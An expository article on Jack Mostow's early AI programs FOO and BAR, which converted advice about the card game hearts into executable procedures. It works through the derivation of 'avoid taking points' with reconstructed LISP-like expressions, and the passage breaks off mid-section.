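# How Mostow's FOO and BAR turned hearts advice into executable procedures

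## What problem were FOO and BAR built to solve?

FOO and BAR were two programs by the computer scientist Jack Mostow that rewrote advice about the card game hearts as procedures a computer player could run. Mostow published on them between 1979 and 1983. The programs worked with advice that players give each other, such as to avoid taking points, get rid of a suit, or not lead a suit that an opponent has run out of. A human beginner can start using such advice almost immediately, but before a program of that period could use it, someone had to work out which facts to check and which card to play for each piece of advice, then write the answer as code. Mostow wanted a machine to do much of the work of figuring this out.

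Accounts of FOO often use the example "avoid taking points." In each round of hearts, every player puts down one card, and one of those cards wins all the others. Some cards carry penalty points, so the advice means not winning a round that contains them. But a player usually has to choose a card before the others have chosen theirs, when nobody has won the round yet. The program therefore has to choose a card using advice that describes only a result.

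### The rules of hearts

Hearts players can't see each other's hands. In each round, called a *trick*, one player *leads* by playing the first card, and the others add one card each in turn. They must *follow suit*, which means playing a card of the suit led, if they have one. A player with no cards in that suit is *void* in it and may play anything. The highest card of the suit led wins the trick, and the winner collects all the cards and leads the next one. For example, if a player leads the two of clubs and everyone else is void in clubs, the two wins even if someone plays the king of diamonds.

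Players try to keep their scores low. In the usual scoring, taking a heart adds one penalty point and taking the queen of spades adds thirteen, so the thirteen hearts and the queen total 26 points. But a player who takes all fourteen of these cards has *shot the moon* and scores zero, and in the common version each opponent gets 26 points instead.

The variant of hearts relevant to FOO has three players, and its rules are in an appendix to Mostow's 1981 doctoral thesis. Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues used the same variant in *Learning to use operational advice* (2000), when they built hearts-playing programs on FOO's results. Unlike in the familiar four-player game, players do not pass cards before play begins. Shooting the moon is allowed, and the jack of diamonds counts, by custom taking ten points off the score of whoever wins it. Fürnkranz and colleagues do not print the point values,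 but the average scores in their tournaments add up to about 15 points a game across the three players. That is close to the 16 that the customary values give when nobody shoots the moon (13 for the hearts, 13 for the queen of spades, less 10 for the jack).

With those rules in place, "avoid taking points" is only a rule of thumb. A player trying to shoot the moon wants to take every point, and most players would accept a heart or two to win the jack. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the advice Mostow worked through with FOO doesn't cover which card to play for either purpose.

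### Advice that a player cannot carry out

Suppose a player holds two hearts, the six and the jack, and moves last in a heart trick, with the nine and four of hearts already on the table. The six would lose the trick, while the jack would win it and take three points. A program can compute this from the visible cards, so "avoid taking points" works as an instruction here.

If the same player sits second, with only the nine on the table, the six is still safe because the nine beats it whatever the third player does. The jack is risky. It avoids taking the trick only if the third player has the queen, king or ace of hearts and plays it, which a sensible opponent with a low heart to spare will not do. If the player has to lead, even the six is uncertain, because it wins whenever neither opponent plays a higher heart. The advice is worded the same way in all three seats, but whether a program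 can act on it depends on what has happened by the time it must move.

Mostow uses three terms to describe this difference. *Advice* states what to do or aim at in a task but not how to do it. An expression is *operational* if the player can evaluate it or carry it out with the data and actions available when it must move. "This card is lower than the highest card so far in the suit led" is operational because the player can look at the cards, but "I will take points in this trick" usually isn't. *Operationalization* converts well-defined advice that is not operational into an executable procedure. The procedure may be only a heuristic, a method that works often enough to be worth following but isn't guaranteed to work.

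The wording of that last definition changed over the years. Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, wrote of transforming "well-defined but non-effective expressions" into ones that a machine can effectively execute. In the theory of computation, an effective method is one that a machine could follow step by step to an answer. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, instead described advice whose terms are data or actions that the advice-taker does not have. The 1979 wording makes being non-operational look like a property of the expression alone, while the 1983 wording makes it a relation between an expression and a particular player. The later wording fits hearts better, because so much in the game depends on the player's seat.

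Two qualifications inside the definition do a lot of work. The advice has to be well-defined, so somebody must first have said exactly what counts as a trick, a point card or taking a card. "Play carefully" would not qualify. The second is the permission to end up with a heuristic. Without it the task would often be hopeless, since a player who has nothing left but high hearts may have no card that is sure to avoid points. (Machine-learning researchers later also used "operationalization" for making an already executable description more useful. With FOO and BAR the question is whether the player can execute the advice at all.)

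Advice can fail to be operational in two ways, and hearts supplies examples of both.

One problem is that the advice depends on data the player cannot see. Mostow's example is the sound advice not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. Say a player leads the king of clubs and one opponent has no clubs. That opponent can play any card, and throws the queen of spades. Unless the third player plays the ace of clubs, the leader takes the queen's thirteen penalty points. To avoid this, the leader needed to know that the opponent had no clubs, but that opponent's hand was hidden.

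The other is that the advice concerns an action or outcome the player does not control. Examples are "avoid taking points" and "flush the queen", which means getting whoever holds the queen of spades to play it. A player can't play an opponent's card, but can lead spades and hope that the holder runs out of other spades to follow with. In the paraphrase that Fürnkranz and colleagues give, the operational form is to lead spades as long as the queen has not been played. A more cautious form is to lead only spades lower than the queen, so that the player doesn't win the trick that contains her.

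The two failures need different repairs. If the program is missing a hidden fact, it can look for evidence in its own hand and in the cards already played. If it can't directly produce an outcome, it needs an action that makes the outcome more likely. The two problems often occur together in play. For example, whether the jack of hearts wins from the second seat depends on whether the third player holds a higher heart, which is hidden, and on whether that player chooses to play it. A procedure for avoiding points has to make some assumption about both.

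### Mostow, Hayes-Roth and the RAND project

Mostow, listed as David J. Mostow in some early documents, began this work with Frederick Hayes-Roth at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. He wrote his doctoral thesis on it at Carnegie Mellon University. The work appeared in a short series of publications, each about one of the two programs.

Mostow and Hayes-Roth published the first major conference paper on this work in 1979, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It presented several techniques for operationalizing advice mechanically, applied them to an example from hearts, and described a system still under construction, presumably FOO, that would do this. *Machine-aided heuristic programming* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979), a RAND note from the same year, presented the work as "a paradigm for knowledge engineering", which means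 getting an expert's knowledge into a program. *Knowledge acquisition, knowledge programming, and knowledge refinement* (Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow, May 1980) reported on the whole two-year RAND project, which also covered planning, debugging and autonomous machine learning, among other topics.

FOO, short for "First Operational Operationalizer", is the subject of Mostow's 1981 thesis, *Mechanical Transformation of Task Heuristics into Operational Procedures*. An appendix to the thesis derives operational versions of eleven pieces of hearts advice. Mostow's 1983 chapter in *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach* also covers FOO and explains how one piece of advice, "avoid taking points", becomes a search procedure.

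Mostow described BAR, the later program, in a 1983 paper he presented at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Like FOO, BAR converts advice by applying a sequence of program transformations, and different sequences can operationalize the same advice in very different ways. Mostow built BAR to do some of the planning of those sequences, although a person still had to choose among its plans. The two names together are a programmers' joke, since "foo" and "bar" are common placeholder names in programming examples.

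### Machine-aided heuristic programming

Mostow and Hayes-Roth called their general scheme *machine-aided heuristic programming*. At the time, people usually built intelligent programs by heuristic programming, in which someone who understood the task, or had interviewed someone who did, wrote its rules of thumb into the code by hand. In the machine-aided version, a person states what the task is and how to do it well, in terms natural to the task, and the system helps turn this into an executable procedure.

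In Mostow and Hayes-Roth's 1979 account, the system first interacts with the user to get a description of the task in ordinary language, advice on performing it, and definitions of the concepts the advice relies on. It translates these into an internal language similar to LISP, the most common programming language in artificial intelligence research at the time. It then operationalizes the knowledge, integrates the separate pieces of advice, and applies them to the task.

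The 1979 scheme describes a complete advice-taker, but FOO was a serious attempt at only its middle stage. According to the lecture notes in Cardiff University's *Example Learning System*, a human had to convert each piece of advice into FOO's own notation before FOO could start. The operational advice that FOO produced came without any indication of how to combine it. Fürnkranz and colleagues found nothing in FOO's results for choosing a card when two pieces of advice recommend different cards, or when one piece recommends half the hand. As of 2000, they also knew of no program that had used those results to play real games of hearts.

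Turning "avoid taking points" into a test that a program can run on a hand of cards was a reasonable problem to single out, because programmers had no method for it beyond thinking hard about each case. Typing definitions into a machine was tedious, but they already knew how to do it. Hearts was a good game for studying the problem. Its rules are short enough to define completely, but, as Cardiff University notes, players have only partial information and there is no known algorithm for winning, so people who want to play well have to rely on general advice.

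RAND's wider project treated operationalization as one step in a longer cycle. Hayes-Roth and his co-authors had a person supply enough concepts, constraints and problem-solving heuristics for the machine to perform at some minimal level. Experience was then supposed to show where that knowledge needed refining. On this view, the first version of a procedure didn't have to be very good, but it had to run so that people could see where it failed.

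Other researchers meant something different by taking advice. Jones (1990), in *Brainstormer*, defines advice as information communicated to help an agent make progress on a problem, which implies that the agent is already at work and has got stuck. As Jones describes it, FOO had no problem solver before the advice arrived and built one from scratch, with the advice as its specification. By contrast, TEIRESIAS, another advice-taking system of the period, helped people extend and debug a program's existing knowledge. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that Mostow's idea of advice also covers useful descriptions of the state of the game, such as whether the queen of spades has already appeared, as well as recommendations about which card to play.

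Jones likens an advice-taker of FOO's kind to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, except that here the source language is at a very high level. As with a compiler, all the rewriting happens before the procedure is used. The procedure then has to cope with whatever hand the player is dealt, which is why Mostow's definition of "operational" is tied to the data available at the moment of the move. But the comparison makes FOO sound more automatic and exact than it was. FOO needed a person to choose each translation step, which a compiler does not. A compiler is also supposed to preserve the program's meaning exactly, whereas a player following a heuristic for avoiding points will sometimes take them.

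## How did FOO represent advice, and what did its rules do?

Once a person had translated it into FOO's notation, "avoid taking points" looked like this, according to Cardiff University:

```
(avoid (take-points me) (trick))
```

The notation follows LISP. The first word inside each pair of parentheses names a concept or operation, and the remaining items are what it applies to, so 2 + 3 is written `(+ 2 3)`. Here `avoid` applies to an event to prevent, `(take-points me)`, and the stretch of play during which to prevent it, `(trick)`. The word `me` stands for the player who follows the advice. `(trick)` has its own parentheses because a trick is also a concept with a definition, even though it needs no further items. In English, the line means "avoid my taking points during the trick."

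The English advice doesn't say whose points to avoid, or for how long. The translator supplied both, using `(trick)` to limit the advice to one trick. A player who follows it by playing the lowest heart may be left with only the king and ace, and may take more points later than that play saved. If the translator had specified the whole deal instead, FOO would have started from advice about a long series of plays, a different and harder problem.

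The lecture page *Automated Advice Taking* lists translation into an internal form and operationalization as separate steps, because the translated advice may still be unusable. For example, a program could store the line above and break it into its parts but have no way to pick a card.

### The language

Mostow and Hayes-Roth described their internal language as typed and applicative as well as LISP-like. Both properties make it easier to rewrite expressions mechanically.

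In an applicative language, a program consists of functions applied to items, without the commands most programming languages have for changing stored values. A line like `x = x + 1` gives `x` a new value, so what `x` means further down depends on which lines have already run. Without such commands, a program can replace an expression with an equal one and leave everything around it alone. FOO needed this because its whole method consisted of replacements.

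In a typed language, every expression has a type, such as card, player or suit. `(take-points me)` makes sense because `me` is a player, while `(take-points clubs)` doesn't. Types also leave fewer possibilities to consider when a program looks for things that might be identical. For example, the player `me` might be the winner of the trick, but can't be the four of clubs.

FOO's language has no commands, but it can describe a game in which things happen in order. In the expressions that Cardiff University reproduces, events are treated like any other items. `scenario` introduces a list of events in the order they happen, and `during` relates a shorter event to a longer one that contains it. A rule can then take apart a description of a trick much as an algebra student takes apart an equation.

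### What FOO needed to know about hearts

A person had to define each concept that the advice used, and each concept that those definitions used in turn. Cardiff University shows what `(trick)` turned into when FOO replaced it, and from that one can read off the definition:

```
(trick)  =  (scenario
              (each p1 (players) (play-card p1))
              (take-trick (trick-winner)))
```

In words, each player plays a card, and then the winner takes the trick. The variable `p1` stands for each player in turn. The definition uses `trick-winner`, which needs its own definition.

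Hearts advice also needs other concepts. The three definitions below are reconstructions in the same style, and Mostow's wording may differ.

```
(take-points p)  =  (exists c (point-cards) (take p c))

(void p s)       =  (not (exists c (cards-in-hand p) (in-suit c s)))

(legal p c)      =  (and (in-hand p c)
                         (or (in-suit-led c) (void p (suit-led))))
```

Under the first definition, a player takes points if they take at least one point card. The other two express being void and having to follow suit, and `legal` covers only a player who is not leading.

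These definitions contain no advice about how to play well, and they would work equally well for a player who wanted to take every point. But the choices made in writing them affect the result. If whoever defines `point-cards` includes the jack of diamonds because it has a point value, "avoid taking points" becomes advice to avoid a card that players usually want.

The definitions also don't show which facts a player can find out. `(void me clubs)` and `(void west clubs)`, where `west` is an opponent, have the same form and unfold in the same way. The player can check the first by looking at their own cards, but usually can't check the second. For Mostow, whether an expression is operational depends on the data and actions available to a particular player, so the definition of `void` isn't enough to determine whether a derivation has reached an expression that the player can use.

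### The parts of a rule

A transformation rule rewrites one formal expression into another. It has a pattern that an expression must fit, sometimes a condition that must also hold, and a result to put in the expression's place. Here is a reconstruction of a rule for case analysis, which splits an expression about a sequence of events into one expression for each event:

```
pattern:    (during (scenario e1 e2) x)
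condition:  x cannot spread over more than one step
result:     (or (during e1 x) (during e2 x))
```

The letters `e1`, `e2` and `x` stand for any events at all. Suppose two tricks remain in a deal and the question is whether the player will take the jack of diamonds. The rule turns this into two smaller questions joined by "or":

```
(during (scenario trick1 trick2) (take me jack-of-diamonds))
   →  (or (during trick1 (take me jack-of-diamonds))
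          (during trick2 (take me jack-of-diamonds)))
```

The rule has this condition because some events need more than one step. In the three-player game, a player can take four hearts over two tricks but not in one, since a trick has only three cards. If the rule applied to "take four hearts", its result would be false in some deals where the original expression was true.

The rule is domain-general because its pattern, condition and result use only general terms, such as `during`, `or` and `exists`, and variables that can stand for anything of the right kind. It would work equally well on a train journey followed by a flight, since a traveller who lost a suitcase on the way lost it either on the train or on the plane. The definitions supply everything specific to hearts. By contrast, "when void in the suit led, throw the queen of spades" is a rule about hearts, and a person who put it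 into FOO would be supplying the kind of answer that FOO was supposed to derive.

A rule can be worded generally and still be of little use outside hearts. Someone who writes rules while working through hearts problems will tend to write the ones those problems need and omit others that a different task would need. The absence of card names from the rules is therefore weaker evidence of generality than successful derivations in other subjects.

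### The main kinds of rule

In Cardiff University's example, FOO applies unfolding, case analysis and partial matching to "avoid taking points", a derivation the next section follows in full. FOO did the rest through simplification, recognition of known concepts and approximation. The examples below are again reconstructions and use other parts of the game.

Unfolding replaces a concept by its definition. With the definition of `void` above, and `west` as an opponent, one step gives:

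```
(void west clubs)
   →  (not (exists c (cards-in-hand west) (in-suit c clubs)))
```

The new expression is longer, but it contains `(cards-in-hand west)`, which is exactly the information the player lacks. No rule can act on that information while it is only implicit in `void`.

Case analysis is useful mainly because some of the cases turn out to be easy or impossible. Simplification then removes them. If somebody plays the jack of diamonds in the first of the two remaining tricks, nobody can take it in the second, so that case is false and drops out:

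```
(or (during trick1 (take me jack-of-diamonds)) false)
   →  (during trick1 (take me jack-of-diamonds))
```

Most simplifications are as basic as reducing "P or false" or "not not P" to "P". A person makes them without noticing, but a program needs a rule for each one. Without these rules, a derivation would fill up with useless fragments.

Partial matching compares two expressions that aren't identical and proposes the conditions under which they would be. For example, take the event of West playing the queen of spades and the event of the leader playing the card led:

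```
(play west queen-of-spades)  with  (play (leader) (card-led))
   →  (and (= west (leader)) (= queen-of-spades (card-led)))
```

Both expressions begin with `play`, so the rule pairs up the terms that follow. The two events are the same if West is the leader and the queen is the card led. The rule thus replaces one question about events with two questions, one about the player and one about the card, which are often easier to answer.

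Cardiff University describes the proposed conditions as a hypothesis. They are exactly right for plays, because each play involves one player and one card, but they can be too narrow for other concepts. If a program matches "the winner of trick one" with "the winner of trick two", the proposed condition is that trick one and trick two are the same trick, but the same player can win two different tricks.

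Recognizing a known concept is unfolding in reverse. When a derivation produces an expression that fits the definition of some concept, the rule puts the concept's name back:

```
(not (exists c (cards-in-hand me) (in-suit c spades)))
   →  (void me spades)
```

This makes the expression shorter. It can also make it usable, if the player already has a way to test the named concept. The name is often not the one that the derivation started from, because the steps in between have changed the pieces. (Since this kind of rule undoes unfolding, a program that applied any rule that fitted could go back and forth between the two forever. Somebody or something has to choose.)

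Approximation replaces an expression with one that is not equivalent but is easier to use. Consider the advice to get rid of a suit. The obvious suit to choose is the one the player can run out of soonest, but that depends on what the opponents will lead. The player can count the cards in their own hand, though:

```
(suit-void-soonest me)  →  (shortest-suit me)
```

With two clubs and three diamonds, this picks clubs. That choice will sometimes be wrong, because the opponents may lead diamonds three times in a row. But the player has to play a card long before knowing whether they will.

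### Rules that preserve meaning and rules that change it

Unfolding, simplification and recognition preserve meaning, so the new expression is true in exactly the situations where the old one was. Case analysis also preserves meaning if its condition holds, and partial matching does if the proposed conditions are the only way for the two expressions to coincide. Approximation doesn't preserve meaning, and it can go wrong in different ways.

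Suppose a player wants to know whether a card in the suit led will lose the trick. Unless the player moves last, the answer depends on what others do. A program could test something else instead:

| Test used in place of "this card will lose" | Relation to the original | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A higher card of the suit is already on the table | Stronger: if it holds, the card certainly loses | Misses cards that a later player will beat |
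| A higher card of the suit is on the table or in a hidden hand | Weaker: it must hold if the card is to lose | Accepts cards that win because an opponent holds the higher card back |
| The card is low | Neither | A six can win and a jack can lose |

Strengthening an expression makes it true in fewer situations, and weakening it does the opposite. Strengthening a goal is safe because achieving the stronger version also achieves the original. For example, a player who wants to lose a trick can do so by playing a card lower than one already on the table, but often no card meets that test.

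The reverse is true of a prohibition such as "don't lead a heart that will win the trick." If a program strengthens "will win" to "no heart in a hidden hand can beat it," the advice forbids the ace but permits the king while an opponent still holds the ace, and the king wins if that opponent keeps the ace back. Weakening the condition to "might win" catches every dangerous lead, but it also forbids every heart in the hand, because even the two wins if both opponents have no hearts. A player with only hearts left would then have no card that the advice allows.

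The same rule can make a procedure more or less cautious, depending on whether the expression it rewrites is part of something to achieve or something to avoid. Partial matching therefore requires care when the aim is to prevent an event, because if its conditions are too narrow, preventing them leaves other ways for the event to happen.

Some transformations give up accuracy but control the direction of the error. Mostow later helped build ABSOLVER, a program that used such transformations. Mostow and Prieditis (1989) applied it to Rubik's Cube and other puzzles in *Discovering admissible heuristics by abstracting and optimizing*. ABSOLVER used abstracting transformations to turn a puzzle into an easier one, whose solution gave a lower bound on the length of a solution to the original. It then used optimizing transformations to compute the bound faster, for example by splitting the easier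 puzzle into independent parts. Because this estimate is never too high, a suitable search that relies on it can still guarantee a shortest solution, whereas "play a low card" comes with no such guarantee.

### Why exact rules are not enough for hidden cards

For some advice, FOO could have avoided all this by using only rules that preserve meaning, perhaps with longer derivations, but that approach is usually impossible when the advice depends on hidden cards.

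Suppose nobody has played a card yet and the player wants to know whether West is void in diamonds. In one possible deal, A, West's only diamond is the three, and East has the four of clubs. Deal B is the same except that West and East have swapped these two cards, so West is void in diamonds. The player's own hand is the same in both deals, so the player sees the same thing in each.

The player can see *v*(*A*) in deal *A* and *v*(*B*) in deal *B*. An operational test can use only what the player can see, so its answer is a function *f*(*v*). Since *v*(*A*) = *v*(*B*), the test gives the same answer for both deals, and that answer is wrong for one of them. But a rule that preserves meaning keeps the right answer in every deal, and so does any chain of such rules. Therefore no such chain can end in an operational test, no matter how many of these rules are added or how fast the computer is.

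The argument applies only where deals that look the same to the player have different answers. Sometimes what the player can see settles a question about hidden cards. In the four-player game, the deal uses all 52 cards, so once play has begun, "some opponent holds the queen of spades" means the same as "I don't hold it and nobody has played it." An exact derivation could replace one with the other, but it couldn't determine which opponent holds the queen unless the play so far had ruled out the other two.

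The opponents' future choices raise the same difficulty, since a player sees the same cards whether the next opponent is about to play high or low.

A program can also have reason to approximate when no information is hidden. Ellman (1988) built POLLYANNA, which generated heuristics for hearts, and he likewise separated reformulations that preserve truth from simplifying assumptions that don't. POLLYANNA started from an intractable theory, one that would take far too long to evaluate, and the assumptions gave up accuracy to save time. A faster computer would reduce the need for these assumptions, but Mostow's player would still have to approximate because it couldn't see West's diamonds.

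If every rule in a derivation preserves meaning, anyone who trusts the rules and the definitions can trust the final procedure without playing a game. One approximate step removes that assurance. Whether picking the shortest suit is a good way to get rid of a suit depends on how opponents play, so the form of the rule can't settle it. POLLYANNA's candidates were tested against a teacher's examples and measured for accuracy and speed. For a procedure that FOO derived, somebody had to judge whether each approximation was sensible, or let the procedure play and count the points.

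## How did "avoid taking points" become a rule for playing a low card?

FOO eventually turned "avoid taking points" into something close to "if your card is in the suit led and the trick might contain points, play a low card." Cardiff University prints five expressions from this derivation, including the advice itself, but skips some steps between them. It covers the entire last part, from not winning a trick with points to playing a low card, only with the words "after a few more steps."

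In the code below, the comment after each semicolon shows whether the expression is printed or reconstructed, and whether the step that produced it is equivalent, conjectured or approximate. Mostow's own steps may have differed from the reconstructed ones.

### Working out how a player takes points

The derivation starts from `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`, and FOO first unfolds `avoid`. To avoid an event is to make sure that it doesn't happen during the stretch of play in question:

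```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(achieve (not (during (trick) (take-points me))))
```

`achieve` marks what follows as a goal for the player to make true. The line means "make sure that I don't take points during the trick." This definition of `avoid` is stricter than the ordinary word, which allows occasional exceptions, because a player who takes even one point during the trick has failed to meet the goal.

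Next, FOO unfolds `(trick)` into the definition given earlier, shortened here with dots:

```
; printed, equivalent
(achieve (not (during (scenario (each p1 ...)
                                (take-trick ...))
                      (take-points me))))
```

The goal is now "make sure that I don't take points while each player plays a card and the winner then takes the trick." The player still can't act on it, because most of what it describes may not have happened when the player has to choose a card. But the expression now lists the two steps of a trick, so case analysis can separate them:

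```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(achieve (not (or (during (each p1 (players) (play-card p1))
                          (take-points me))
                  (during (take-trick (trick-winner))
                          (take-points me)))))
```

This means that I must not take points while the players are putting down their cards or while the winner is collecting them. The split is exact because a player takes each card at a single moment, so the taking can't span both steps.

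Nobody takes a card while the cards are still going down. A person knows this from having watched a trick, but a program has to get it from the definitions. It could unfold `play-card`, find that this only moves a card from a hand to the table, and conclude that no taking can happen there. In Casino, a card game in which playing a card can capture others from the table at once, the same case would have stayed in. In hearts it is false, and simplification removes it:

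```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(achieve (not (during (take-trick (trick-winner))
                      (take-points me))))
```

The goal is now "make sure that I don't take points when the winner takes the trick." A human reader immediately sees that I take points only if I am the winner, but the expression doesn't contain that connection yet. FOO has to find it by examining what the two events involve.

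Cardiff University mentions only the unfolding of `take-points` at this stage. However, the next printed expression has the winner taking a single card, `c1`, so FOO must have unfolded `take-trick` too. Taking a trick presumably meant taking each of the cards played, which allows another case analysis with one case for each card. At the center of the result is a pair of events:

```
; part of a printed expression, equivalent
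(during (take (trick-winner) c1)
        (take me c2))
```

Two `exists` clauses around this pair introduce `c1` as one of the cards played and `c2` as a point card, and the goal is still to avoid this situation. A literal reading is "make sure that there is no card c1 in the trick and no point card c2 such that I take c2 while the winner takes c1." This looks less usable than the original advice. With three cards in the trick and fourteen penalty cards in the deck, there are 42 pairs, and the player can't check any of them before the trick is over.

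The expression also shows that the goal ignores how many points the player takes. One point card is enough to make `exists` true, so taking the two of hearts is as much a failure as taking the queen of spades. The definition of `take-points` already lacked this distinction before unfolding. This omission will matter later, when a player has no way to lose the trick.

What FOO has gained is a pair of events with the same form. Both `(take (trick-winner) c1)` and `(take me c2)` describe somebody taking a card, so partial matching can compare them term by term. It pairs the trick winner with me, and `c1` with `c2`:

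```
; reconstructed, conjectured
(achieve (not (exists c1 (cards-played)
                (exists c2 (point-cards)
                  (and (= (trick-winner) me)
                       (= c1 c2))))))
```

This step is a conjecture because `during` requires only that one event happen within another, while the match makes them the same event. The conjecture is correct in hearts because taking a card involves one player and one card, and contains no smaller takings. In a partnership game, where a trick won by my partner also counts for me, I could take a point card without winning the trick, and the match would miss that case.

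The rest is tidying up. If `c1` and `c2` are the same card, the two `exists` clauses together mean that some card in the trick is a point card. The condition about the winner doesn't depend on which card it is, so it can move outside. FOO can then recognize "some card in the trick is a point card" as a concept with its own name:

```
; printed, equivalent once the match is accepted
(achieve (not (and (have-points (card-played))
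                   (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

(`card-played` is presumably a slip for `cards-played`, the name in the expression before it.)

In English, this is "don't win a trick that has points." Most hearts players would have immediately read the advice this way, but FOO started with a definition of taking points that didn't mention winning. The derivation makes the link to winning explicit, which matters because the player's choice of card affects the outcome by affecting who wins. The goal still succeeds or fails in the same cases as before.

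### From "don't win" to "play low"

"Don't win a trick that has points" is still not operational unless the player moves last. Cardiff University skips some steps, then prints a goal that applies `>=` to two statements, `(and (in-suit-led (card-of me)) (possible (trick-has-points)))` and `(low (card-of me))`.

The `>=` is almost certainly a misprint. In LISP, it tests whether one number is at least as large as another, but here it joins statements that are true or false. Swapping the characters gives `=>`, an implication arrow, and the goal then means that if my card is in the suit led and the trick might have points, my card should be low. The printed line is also missing its last closing parenthesis, which suggests a copying error.

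If the arrow is an implication, a few ordinary steps lead most of the way there. "Not both A and B" means the same as "if A, then not B", so FOO could rewrite the goal as follows:

```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(achieve (=> (trick-has-points)
             (not (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

"If the trick has points, I must not be the winner." Now the program can unfold `trick-winner`. I win exactly when my card is in the suit led and no other card of that suit beats it. There are therefore two ways not to win: play a card of another suit, or play one that somebody beats. Moving the question of suit into the "if" part gives:

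```
; reconstructed, equivalent
(achieve (=> (and (in-suit-led (card-of me))
                  (trick-has-points))
             (beaten (card-of me))))
```

Here `beaten` means that somebody else's card in the suit led is higher. The goal is now "if my card is in the suit led and the trick has points, somebody must beat my card." The expression now includes the player's own card, `(card-of me)`, which is the only thing in the trick that the player directly controls.

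It already has the same form as the printed result, but FOO still has to replace `trick-has-points` and `beaten`, which both depend on the whole trick. For a player who moves first or second, no exact rule can turn them into tests on visible cards, so FOO has to approximate them.

It replaces "the trick has points" with "the trick might have points":

```
; reconstructed, approximate but cautious
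(achieve (=> (and (in-suit-led (card-of me))
                  (possible (trick-has-points)))
             (beaten (card-of me))))
```

A program can use its own hand and the cards played so far to work out what is possible. The change is cautious because the tricks that might have points include all the tricks that do.

The drawback is that the condition rules out very few tricks. Early in a deal, almost any club trick might have points, because an opponent with no clubs could throw a heart on it. Experienced players often get rid of the ace of clubs in an early round, when everyone probably still has some clubs. A player following FOO's rule would play a low club instead and still have the ace when the others began running out of clubs.

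FOO's other approximation replaces `beaten` with `low`, for which there is a simple argument. A player whose card in the suit led has rank *x* wins if *x* > *y*, where *y* is the highest rank anyone else plays in that suit. For any fixed *y*, lowering *x* may turn a win into a loss but never the reverse. So whatever the player believes about *y*, a lower card is never more likely to win, provided that the others would play the same cards either way.

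Suppose the player sits second with the six and jack of hearts, and the three of hearts is on the table. The third player has only one heart, which is equally likely to be any of the other ten. The six wins if that heart is the two, four or five, a chance of 3 in 10. The jack also beats the seven, eight, nine and ten, so its chance of winning is 7 in 10. Three points are at stake, so playing the six instead of the jack reduces the expected penalty from 2.1 points to 0.9.

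The approximation is useful because the player didn't need those odds to choose the six. But the rule discards *y*, so it doesn't depend on the cards on the table, what the opponents are likely to hold, or how many of them have yet to play.

"Low" also needs a definition before a program can run the rule. It could mean the lowest card the player holds in the suit, a reading the argument above supports. It could also mean any card below a fixed rank, such as eight, but then a player holding only the nine and queen would have no low card to play. The printed expression doesn't show which meaning Mostow intended.

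The derivation needed its long exact part even though the resulting rule was only approximate. The expression `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))` doesn't mention a card that could be low, and `(card-of me)` appears only after FOO has connected taking points with winning the trick, and winning with card rank. Ellman used exact steps in a similar way in POLLYANNA, where truth-preserving reformulations made the simplifying assumptions more powerful.

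### Last to play with the 4, 10 and king

Suppose a player moves last in a heart trick. An opponent led the jack, the next player added the 6, and the last player holds the 4, 10 and king of hearts. The trick has points, and the player must follow suit.

For this player, "don't win a trick that has points" is already operational. The other two cards are face up, so a program can try each card in the hand and check who would win. The exact goal allows the 4 and the 10, because the jack on the table beats both, but not the king, which would win the trick and take three points.

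If "low" means "lowest", FOO's printed rule allows only the 4. Playing the 4 avoids points on this trick, but the 10 is usually the better play. The 4 loses whenever the 10 would, so it is the more useful card to keep as long as the player wants to lose heart tricks. Suppose one opponent later leads the seven of hearts, the other plays the five, and our player is last again. A player who kept the 4 can lose the trick, but one who kept the 10 and king has to win it and takes three points.

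Fürnkranz and colleagues give a different version under the name "Avoid Taking Points (Low card)." In their paraphrase, if the current trick has points, the player should "play a card that is lower than the current highest card." This rule allows both the 4 and the 10, as the original goal does. It doesn't prefer the 10, so a program using it would still need a way to choose between them.

Their version, for a player following suit, is the safe test described earlier, which checks whether a card already on the table beats the player's own. Unlike "low", it takes the cards on the table into account.

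The shared name suggests that the two versions may be loose descriptions of one rule in Mostow's thesis, with "low" meaning "lower than the current highest." But their conditions also differ. In the version Cardiff University prints, it is enough that the trick might have points, while in the paraphrase the trick must have them already. The table shows what follows in four positions, taking "low" to mean "lowest":

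| Position | Printed rule | Paraphrase by Fürnkranz and colleagues | Cards certain to avoid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, with the jack and 6 of hearts on the table; holds the 4, 10 and king of hearts | 4 | 4 or 10 | 4 and 10 |
| Second, with the 9 of clubs on the table; holds the 3 and jack of clubs | 3 | Doesn't apply | 3 |
| Leading; holds the 2 and ace of hearts | 2 | Doesn't apply | None |
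| Last, with the 10 of spades and 3 of hearts on the table; holds the queen and king of spades | Queen | No card qualifies | None |

In the club trick, the third player might have no clubs and throw the queen of spades. The printed rule guards against this, while the paraphrase applies only after a point card has appeared, which may be too late. When the player leads, there is no current highest card to compare with. Under the printed rule, the player still leads the two of hearts, which is sensible but would win the trick if both opponents were out of hearts.

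Comparing a card with those on the table works best for the last player, while "play low" is more useful to a player who moves early. As Jones notes, FOO received its advice before any game was under way, so it couldn't fit the rule to a particular position. It could have used one more case analysis to split the goal by seat and kept an exact test for the last player, but the printed rule has no such split.

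### When the player can't lose the trick

In the last row of the table, either spade wins the trick. With the king, the player takes one point, for the heart already there. With the queen, the player takes fourteen, because the queen itself is worth thirteen. Under the printed rule, the player plays the queen because it is the lower card.

A human player would play the king without much thought and hope to throw the queen later on a trick that someone else wins. Playing low made sense because it makes losing the trick more likely. That reason no longer applies when losing the trick is impossible, but the rule still leads to playing the lowest card.

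Keeping the exact goal wouldn't have fixed this. "Don't win a trick that has points" rules out the queen and the king equally, because under its definition taking one point counts the same as taking fourteen. A better rule would need a goal that counts points, such as "take as few points as possible." Changing `avoid` to `achieve not` removed that flexibility.

### When the player can't follow suit

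Suppose an opponent leads the jack of clubs and the next player throws the two of hearts. Our player holds only the queen of spades, the ace of hearts and the three of diamonds. None of these is in the suit led, so the "if" part of FOO's rule is false and the rule allows all three.

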